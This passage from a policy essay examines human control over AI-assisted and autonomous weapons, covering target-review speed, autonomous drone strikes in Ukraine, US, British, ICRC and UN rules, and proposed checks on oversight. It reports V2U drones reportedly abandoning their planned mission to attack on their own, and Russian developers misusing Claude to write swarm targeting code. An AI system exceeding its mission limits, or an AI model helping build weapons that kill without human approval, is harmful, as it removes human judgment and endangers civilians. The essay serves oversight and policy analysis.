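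How often people refused targets also matters, but the public figures don't include the total number suggested. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS reports that American forces struck more than 1,000. These are probably versions of the same number rather than separate counts showing that people refused almost nothing.

Two invented commands illustrate how much a strike total leaves out. Each strikes 1,000 targets in a day.

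| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,150 | 1,002 |
| Refusals | 150 | 2 |
| Median time per file, before the day of the strike | 40 minutes | None |
| Median time per file, on the day | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Files checked against a recent image from outside the target database | 1,100 | 30 |

Both commands could truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

At Minab, the most useful records would have been those of independent checks. For each target, they would give the date of the latest image, the name of the person who looked at it and any source from outside the target database. An investigator could then count how many of the first 1,000 targets relied on images several years old. The school might have been a rare exception, or one of many outdated entries, the rest of which happened to still be correct.

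All of this has to be compared with what the strikes hit, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who assess that. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials said the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the school before the strike.

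The centre is also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, which it may need because it has only nine people. But if the assistant relies on the same database as the officers who planned a strike, it could again misclassify a school as a military site.

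## Strikes approved against an area or a kind of target

The officers who approved strikes in Gaza and Iran were given a name or an address. With some weapons, a person chooses only an area, a time and a kind of target, and software chooses the specific target after launch. News reports in June and August 2026 described two attacks in Ukraine in which drones apparently killed people in this way.

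### Earlier weapons that search for targets

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, has worked like this since around 1990. It can circle for hours until its seeker detects a suitable signal. It caused little controversy for decades, probably because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air defence radar.

In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces on the government's side had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, against retreating soldiers in 2020. The panel said such weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning that they could attack without a data link. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, although some news outlets presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed people. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve each attack.

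Russia's Lancet also has a reputation for autonomy that the evidence doesn't support well. In the usual procedure, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (May 2026), a reconnaissance drone finds the target, and people at a ground station select it and send its position to the Lancet. One operator said he could switch on software for the final approach. The manufacturer has credited the Lancet with hitting fast naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

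The evidence on the V2U, a newer Russian drone, is stronger because it comes from captured hardware. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025. According to CSIS, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have approved their strikes after launch.

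The hardware doesn't show how a V2U chooses its targets, though. CSIS cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision. But a person could have redirected them, since V2Us still had modems the following month. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* also notes that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a pilot can fly one through its camera.

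### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the Ukrainian test public on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 in "Terminator mode". They had no video feed or other link to a person, and were to attack whatever their software recognised in a chosen area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

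UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths. Nobody has published the inspection footage or the drones' software. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Kokhanovskyy had some reason to present the test as a success, because he sells drones and was speaking at an embassy press event while officials and companies were discussing looser rules on autonomous targeting. But he was also admitting to something that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit, so he is less likely to have made it up entirely.

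Even if his account is accurate, the software may have recognised only the truck, with the soldiers in or beside it. Other weapons were hitting the same heavily contested area, so some of the damage found in the inspection may not have come from the drones. If the inspection found everything the drones hit, at least seven of the ten added nothing to the result. They may have missed, crashed, found no target or hit the truck after another drone already had.

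The inspection also can't support the claim that everything in the area would die. Piloted drones can find a wrecked truck, but not one that escaped because the software didn't recognise it. And they can't establish whether one of the soldiers was already wounded or trying to surrender when the attacking drone arrived.

Niles says in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company has not repeated the trial. An academic told New Scientist that this suggests keeping people involved works better militarily. That may be right, but the ministry's rules would explain the lack of a second test just as well.

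### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider relay the newspaper's evidence, which comes mostly from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

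| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two other drones of this kind contained a small Nvidia computer | Reporters photographed the wreckage, and Nvidia identified its product from the pictures |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands | Ukrainian investigators' examination of wreckage |
| The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals | Ukrainian officials |
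| The computer held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian experts, who could read the memory because nobody had encrypted it |
| Operators sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to find propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building | The Ukrainian side's reconstruction |

The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. As of July, no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip was inside a Molniya recovered after another strike, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The photographs that Nvidia examined have since largely settled what the computer is, but they don't show what it was doing during the attack.

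The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone near the end of its flight. They don't prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. The best evidence for target selection is the code, which outsiders have not been able to examine. If the Ukrainian experts read the code correctly, the Molniya had changed quickly. The version that CSIS described in May needed an operator to lock on to a target, and then followed a patch of contrast without identifying the object.

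Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. But according to the Ukrainian account, the software's choice of target did not directly cause the deaths, because the drone hit something on its way to a propane tank, as a drone with fixed coordinates might have done. The people who launched it had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. If the drone had reached the tank, the explosion could have killed even more people.

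Without a link, nobody had the chance to notice the building, or the people sheltering near it, and turn the drone away.

### Whether approving a category is a decision about the target

Defenders of these weapons can compare them to artillery. An officer who orders a barrage chooses an area and a time, and the gun crew often never sees the people it fires at. A homing torpedo is even more similar to a searching drone, because the crew fires it toward a ship and its sonar may determine which ship it hits. Most people would agree that someone decided on those attacks. On this view, the officer who releases a searching drone has made the same kind of decision and is responsible for the result.

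The opposing view is that the officer never judged what the weapon struck. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes of Zaporizhzhia that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The software learns what a propane tank or a truck generally looks like, but no person has looked at the particular truck struck and considered who is in it. Once jamming cuts the link, the only human input is what the operators entered before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz worries that the operators could escape blame for deaths they never specifically intended.

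A searching drone can be more or less dangerous to civilians than artillery. A shell lands near the point where the crew aimed it, while the drone flies towards anything that resembles its target, so a civilian van with a similar shape is in danger anywhere in the search area. But an artillery barrage across the same area would hit people whom a drone with good recognition software would ignore. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece by the security specialist Matthew Rosenquist, argues that autonomous weapons are not necessarily unlawful or unethical if armies direct them only at military targets.

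Approving each target separately also does not guarantee a careful decision. An officer who spends an hour studying an empty valley before releasing a drone into it may have more influence over who dies than one who spends 20 seconds on each name. When an officer approves a strike against an area, that influence depends on how well the officer can predict what the weapon will find there.

### Search time, area and civilians

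How well anyone can make that prediction depends largely on how long the weapon searches, how large the area is, and how likely civilians are to enter it. Suppose *C* civilian vehicles are in the area at launch, *r* more arrive each hour, the search lasts *T* hours, and the software mistakes a share *f* of civilian vehicles for targets. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then *f* × (*C* + *rT*), if there are enough drones to attack everything the software identifies as a target. A larger area increases *C*, and usually also *r*, because more roads lead into it.

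The table uses invented figures for three places. In each, the software recognises 80 percent of enemy vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for enemy ones.

| | Abandoned village at the front | 10 km of supply road | City district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles at launch | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles arriving | 1 every 10 hours | 20 an hour | 200 an hour |
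| Enemy vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of attacked vehicles that are civilian | About 1 in 5,000 | 7 percent | 79 percent |

With the same accuracy, the software is almost always right in the village and usually wrong in the city. A manufacturer's recognition rate is therefore little help in judging whether a release is acceptable unless the officer also knows how many civilians will be there.

A longer search also makes the officer's check of the road before launch less useful, however careful it was, because the officer can't check vehicles that arrive later. In a five-minute search of the supply road, three-quarters of the civilian vehicles that the drones might meet are already there at launch. That share falls to a third in a 30-minute search and 8 percent in a three-hour search. If the number of enemy vehicles stays the same, the civilian share of attacked vehicles rises from 3 percent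 to 7 percent and then 25 percent over the same three search times.

The Harpy does badly on the first two variables because it can search a large area for hours. But it looks for a signal that few civilian objects produce, so *f* is very small. The main danger would be that it strikes a civilian radar that resembles a military one, or a military radar that an enemy has placed beside a school.

The search in the Bakhmut test was probably short, because small quadcopters have limited batteries. Most residents had left that part of the front by 2024, although some had stayed. The drones' target list is the larger concern. If the software really attacked everything it recognised, including people, it had no obvious way to spare a resident, a medic or a soldier with raised hands. Calibre Defence notes that armoured vehicles are easy to distinguish from other objects, but both armies also move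 soldiers in civilian vehicles. A drone restricted to tanks could therefore have a much lower *f* than one that attacks any vehicle.

At Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, the area was one petrol station and the search could have been very brief. But civilians were almost certain to be nearby, so limiting the area and the search time offered them little protection. The operators made a real human decision when they approved a category of target, but a bad one, because they could have foreseen this danger without knowing anything about the software.

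Defenders of area decisions also have to assume that the weapon stays in its area. If the seven V2Us did leave their planned mission to attack a cluster of vehicles, whoever launched them chose neither the place nor the victims.

Some developers are working on software that would make the prediction even harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small team of probably freelance Russian developers who misused its AI model, Claude, to write code for a drone swarm. They designed the software to select targets, including people, and detonate without a person's approval. They trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", with no obvious category for civilians. Anthropic found that they had tested the software in simulation and on electronic hardware, but found no evidence of a strike. It banned the accounts.

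### Why armies want weapons that need no link

A drone that chooses its own target is useful to an army mainly because it can continue its attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Software that can search for targets could complete some strikes that terminal guidance can't, including those where the drone loses its link before the pilot has seen a target.

Approving strikes against an area or a kind of target can also save labour. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025. If each flight occupied a pilot for half an hour, that would be 1,100 hours of piloting in a month. Drones that need no pilot would save all of those hours, though soldiers would still have to prepare and launch them. Under the fan-out formula, there is no limit to how many weapons one person can release if the weapons need no attention after launch.

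The Nvidia computer is also cheap, at a few hundred dollars compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. CSIS puts the earliest Molniya at about $300, so the computer could double the price of the simplest version, but that is worth paying if the drone would otherwise lose its link and crash.

These advantages come with military drawbacks. The army gets no video, so it must send other drones to see what it hit, as Kokhanovskyy's company did. It can't easily learn why a drone missed, and several drones may attack the same wreck. Its own soldiers are also at risk, because software that can't tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one is safe to release only where there are no friendly troops. An army with a working link and enough pilots would often do better to keep using them.

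Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those attacks. The Crimean tests seem to conflict with the ministry's rule that a person must verify the target, unless the ministry exempts tests or applies the rule only to attacks on people.

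Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations easier to deny. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a good deal only because some of the drones failed to explode and their makers had not encrypted the memory. Russia could add encryption with a software update.

### A lock before jamming and a launch without one

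The American directive classes a drone as semi-autonomous if its operator has locked on to an object, and as autonomous if it searches for a kind of target. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the two differ less than most policymakers have wanted to admit, because a semi-autonomous drone can also navigate by itself and finish its attack under jamming. Once the link has failed, nobody can call off either drone, and either can hit the wrong object.

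A lock still matters because somebody has looked at the particular object and could have rejected it. It also usually leaves less time for things to change. On the supply road in the example, ten civilian vehicles would arrive during a 30-minute search. The flight after a lock at one kilometre takes 36 seconds, and a civilian vehicle would arrive during about one in five such flights.

That difference disappears if the lock comes early enough. The attack drone that received photographs of a parked car would count as semi-autonomous, even though at its intended range it could arrive an hour after a person chose the car. A drone that searched an abandoned village for five minutes would count as autonomous, although the officer who released it would have much more recent information.

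Manufacturers' descriptions can also be too vague to show whether a human approves a strike on a specific target or on an area or kind of target. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers describe the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, as striking by itself after operators determine the target during planning. That target could be one particular truck or any truck at a certain crossroads.

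In other cases, whether a person or the software picks the specific target depends on jamming during the flight. Ukraine said the drones that hit Russian aircraft at their bases in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. If the signal held, a pilot flew the drone into a particular bomber. If the signal failed after the pilot had picked a bomber, the software finished the attack. If it failed earlier, the software had to choose among the parked aircraft, and the person had approved only an airfield and a kind of target.

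## Rules on human control and ways to check it

An American military service that wanted a drone like those used in the raid on Russia's airfields would have to classify it long before launch, and the classification would determine which officials had to approve it. Most rules on human control apply at that early stage. They cover what a weapon must let a person do in much more detail than what the person does when firing it.

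### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum decision time and does not require a person to approve each target. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

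Nobody has officially defined "appropriate" levels of human judgment. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the UN said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. This is reasonable, since a rule requiring ten minutes for every firing decision would make missile defence impossible and might still allow too little time to decide whether to strike an office block. But outsiders can check how the military applies a flexible standard only if it publishes which level it chose for each weapon and why, and the Pentagon does not.

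Another clause, which is easier to test, requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A drone that left its planned mission to attack a cluster of vehicles, as Russian V2Us reportedly did, would not meet this requirement.

### Why semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review

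The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

A semi-autonomous weapon needs neither approval. The exemption makes sense if the operator who selects each target prevents the mistakes the review is meant to prevent. But it applies equally whether a drone's operator studies the image for a minute or accepts every target the software marks.

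Exempt weapons don't need approval from senior officials, who could refuse the project, but they still have to pass realistic tests and follow the directive's interface rules. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they select only equipment as targets. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify when it defends a base against missiles, although a battery in that mode killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003.

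The exemption also depends on intention, since it covers semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Tan writes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the service later removed that step, the directive would require a senior review, but somebody would have to report the change.

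The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argues for "hardcoding" human control instead of relying on definitions. That could make it harder to switch a weapon quietly to autonomous operation, but it could not ensure that the person looks carefully before approving.

The directive calls for officials to document each exemption before development and again before fielding, but outsiders can't count how many weapons have passed, failed or avoided the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that they were still mostly unwilling to share information.

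Congress may fill in some of the detail. A week after the White House ordered a new directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also write the existing senior review into law. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its sponsors do not see the requirements as slowing adoption.

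In July, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), proposed requirements beyond those in the directive. It appears to make an exception for intercepting incoming missiles and other munitions, where the attack determines how long defenders have to respond.

### The Red Cross, Britain, Ukraine and the UN

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has argued for banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants rules that restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and keep them away from civilians. It also wants a person to supervise each weapon and be able to intervene in time.

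These limits would reduce the expected number of mistaken attacks, as a shorter search did in the supply-road example. They would also have ruled out the attacks in Ukraine. If the software near Bakhmut attacked soldiers, it did what the proposed ban on targeting people would prohibit, and a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. The limits would allow the Harpy to target radars, but might not allow it to search for hours. The ICRC does not insist that a person approve every target, so its position is less strict than "human in the loop" for radars and military tanks, but it is much stricter for people.

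Since 2022, Britain has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising an attack or setting limits beforehand. Ukraine's written rule is the strictest because it requires a person to verify the target, but the tests near Bakhmut and in Crimea suggest that the rule has exceptions or has been broken.

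The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has tried to combine these approaches. By 2025 its working text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term that the ICRC and many governments prefer. The text also included limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

| Rule | Standard | Must a person approve each target? | Legal force |
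|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change |
| ICRC position | Limits on use, with supervision and timely intervention | No, but an autonomous weapon may never target people | A recommendation |
| British policy | Context-appropriate human involvement | Not always | Ministry policy |
| Ukrainian policy | A person verifies the target and decides to strike | Yes | Ministry rules |
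| UN working text, 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | No | None yet |

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, Jurist reports. The expert group will instead draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

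The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss chair called the agreement a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down.

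Even a binding instrument might not cover most of the strikes that killed civilians in Gaza and Iran. The working text concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as the drones in Zaporizhzhia. An officer's approval of a name or a building from a list counts as human intervention, even when it is quick.

### Anthropic's contract and the same dividing line

That distinction was also central to the dispute in early 2026 over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted partially autonomous ones. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and said it had no plans for weapons without human involvement.

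American policy allows fully autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, so the two sides could agree about present plans and still disagree about the contract. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the directive, but they covered the same step in the targeting sequence, so they did not stop the model from ranking thousands of targets for people to approve.

In June, the White House memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company could block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. It also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see this as a response to the dispute. The government has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off software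 during a battle, but it also loses an outside party that could refuse uses that party considers unsafe.

### Control at the strike, or before it

Stop Killer Robots and other supporters of "meaningful human control" want a person to judge each attack. They argue that the law of war places duties on people, and that whether a strike is lawful can depend on who is nearby at the time. They also argue that a machine can't take responsibility for a death, and that letting one choose a human target reduces a person to sensor data. Their argument is strongest for attacks on vehicles on a road, where information goes out of date within minutes. Human judgment offers less protection when the person deciding has only 20 seconds and the target's name.

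The American approach allows people to exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test a weapon, train its operators and decide where to send it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write that many consider this more practical for swarms and for threats that arrive faster than people can react. They report that the main criticism is that vague assurances about design, especially from the contractor, can hide who is accountable. They argue that neither approach has measurable criteria for how much control or judgment is enough.

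The Tornado shootdown supports part of each argument. The people who set the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile had far more time than the crew, and narrower criteria might have prevented the accident. But the people who set them could not have known that this aircraft's transponder would fail, so someone would have had to discover the failure on the day.

Mary Cummings, the former Navy pilot whose Tomahawk research found a potential for automation bias, has proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. She argues that people under stress make mistakes, so requiring their approval may add errors rather than remove them. Under her proposal, rigorous tests should have to show that a weapon performs better than people would in the same conditions. She does not assume that today's weapons would pass, and has often warned that computer vision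 is brittle.

Someone who can only accept or refuse the software's proposed targets can prevent wrong strikes but can't add them. They can also refuse correct targets, which may leave an enemy launcher free to fire. People add wrong strikes when they choose targets themselves or override a correct identification. On the Vincennes, crew members falsely reported that the aircraft was descending while the computer showed it climbing. Cummings' argument is therefore stronger where people identify targets than where they can only veto them.

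Certification also requires many tests. If a weapon's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, it passes *n* trials without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 1,000, *n* has to be about 3,000 for that probability to fall below 5 percent. In 2003, Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a new system would do better would take about 61,000 friendly sorties without a mistake. Simulation can supply some of them, but only if it includes faults like the Tornado's silent transponder.

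Passing tests in one place may also be weak evidence of how a system will perform elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, partly because engineers kept adjusting it to the test conditions. In the United States, the Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check performance under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

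A certificate for the weapon does not cover the target list. A missile that hit the school in Minab at the exact aim point in the database would have passed an accuracy test.

### What each check would find

Armies could measure human control far better than they do now. The proposals below address different conditions for real control: time to decide, independent evidence, freedom to refuse, and refusals that remove errors.

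| Check | What it could detect | Cost in speed | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of review times and refusals | Approvals too quick for a competent check | Almost none | US Senate draft would require target-selection records |
| Planted false targets | The share of errors that reviewers catch | A few percent more files | No known use in targeting |
| Limits on weapons per operator | Crews at risk of overload | Fewer strikes per person | No published numerical limit |
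| Interface standards | Screens that mislead or confuse | Seconds per decision | Partly, in the American directive |
| A working abort | Weapons that can't obey a late refusal | Small with a link, large without one | Partly, in the American directive |
| Oversight triggered by behaviour | AI that fails in new conditions | Longer testing before use | None, though British guidance has some of the elements |

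Logging review times is the easiest place to start, because the software can do it automatically. But if a commander set a two-minute minimum, some officers would open the file and wait without reviewing it. Review times alone also can't show whether officers were free to refuse, so the log should record who reversed a refusal and how many steps it took to refuse compared with approving.

An army could check the decisions afterwards by giving a random sample of approved files to people who took no part in the strikes. If about 10 percent of the targets were wrong, 384 files, or 3 percent of the 13,000 targets in Iran, would be enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Two people spending an hour each on every file would need a total of 64 twelve-hour shifts, and could do the work without delaying any strikes. The sample would miss valid targets that reviewers had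 refused, so the army would have to sample those separately.

Planting false targets among the files that reviewers check can reveal a problem with their reviews before the next strike. Airport security services already test screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Adding 50 planted files to 1,000 real ones would increase the reviewers' work by 5 percent, but would give only a rough estimate of the share of false targets they catch. If they caught 14 of the 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 42 percent.

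Planted errors can also help show why reviewers miss mistakes. If reviewers catch 60 percent of them in quiet hours and 20 percent in busy ones, they probably need more time. If they catch 20 percent in both, more time is unlikely to help much, and the army should check whether reviewers have any evidence besides the software's label. The drawback, as with the Australian trainees, is that reviewers may lose trust in the software.

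A limit on weapons per operator is easy to check, but the number of decisions matters more than the number of weapons. In the earlier example, one person ran ten guided drones on ten-minute missions and got about 45 hits an hour. If each decision needs a three-minute check and the operator should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, the limit is two drones. The operator would get nine hits an hour, still about ten times as many as a pilot would get flying by hand over a bad link. An army that wanted all 45 hits would need five operators. A numerical limit would therefore greatly reduce the labour saving but keep much of the gain from guidance.

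Interface standards can prevent misunderstandings that extra time would not fix. The American directive already calls for screens that clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A display that met this standard would have shown the Patriot director that returning a launcher to ready would let it fire. The standard does not require the screen to show the date of the latest image or the source of the evidence, information that would have been more useful at Minab. Including it would add a few seconds to an officer's review of each file, and much more if the officer acted on it. Trials with planted errors could then test whether people notice the new information.

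An abort command can let a human refuse an attack even after launch. The directive's ethical principles require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and testers can measure this by sending stop commands under jamming and counting how many arrive before impact. It is hard to decide what a weapon should do when no command can reach it. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 80 of 100 guided drones after the pilot has locked on, and three-quarters of the drones that continue hit their targets. If every drone that loses its link aborts, the army gets 15 hits, compared with 75 if they all continue.

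Time and area limits would reduce the operational advantages much less. A drone that needs 36 seconds to reach a target one kilometre away could break off its attack after 45 seconds, or when the target leaves the area the pilot has looked at. These limits would stop the drone from following a truck into the next village, but they would not stop it from striking the truck if the truck had just pulled up beside a bus.

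Someone also has to give the order to stop, which took the Gettysburg's strike group almost five minutes. Recording when crews stopped in time would help show how often the safeguard works. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate draft includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would include some cases that accident investigations leave out, in which crews rightly refused to fire, if crews could report near misses without damaging their careers.

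### Oversight based on what a system does

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a test for which systems need extra scrutiny that doesn't rely on labels such as "human in the loop". A system qualifies if it depends on machine learning that creates risks, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar conditions, and if it contributes to decisions about lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

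This proposal would close the gap that lets semi-autonomous weapons skip the American senior review. It would cover a drone with machine-learning guidance even if a pilot confirms every lock, and it could cover headquarters software that ranks targets. Such systems would face performance benchmarks, tests in unfamiliar conditions, audits of failures and monitoring after they entered service. Measured performance would determine how much oversight is enough, so the paper does not call for a person to approve every low-level decision.

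Most of the delay would come before fielding, but that can still matter in a war. Ukrainian companies change their software constantly, and a month of testing for each version could leave crews with guidance that the enemy had already learned to defeat. Testing on a fixed set of videos might take hours instead, with a full trial only after a large change, but the rules would have to define "large". The paper criticises the American directive for not specifying which updates are substantial enough for a new review, or how often officials should re-examine a model that keeps learning.

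Britain's 2024 guidance comes closest to this approach. Simmons-Edler and colleagues praise it for proposing certification, outside audits and a ban on delegating certain decisions, but note that it isn't binding regulation and doesn't settle how to validate software that adapts. For international standards, they prefer a voluntary group of governments that regularly updates shared tests, with each government examining its own weapons. This arrangement could move faster than the talks in Geneva and would protect military secrets, but outsiders would have to rely on each government's account of its own results.

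The first part of the test also depends on how engineers built the system, although the test's name suggests that it concerns only behaviour. The Patriot of 2003 classified tracks with fixed rules, so this oversight would probably not have covered it, even though its crews faced many of the same problems. An old database of buildings would not be covered either, unless it fed into software that qualified. A trigger based only on whether a system proposes or selects targets would cover all of these, but it would require many more reviews.
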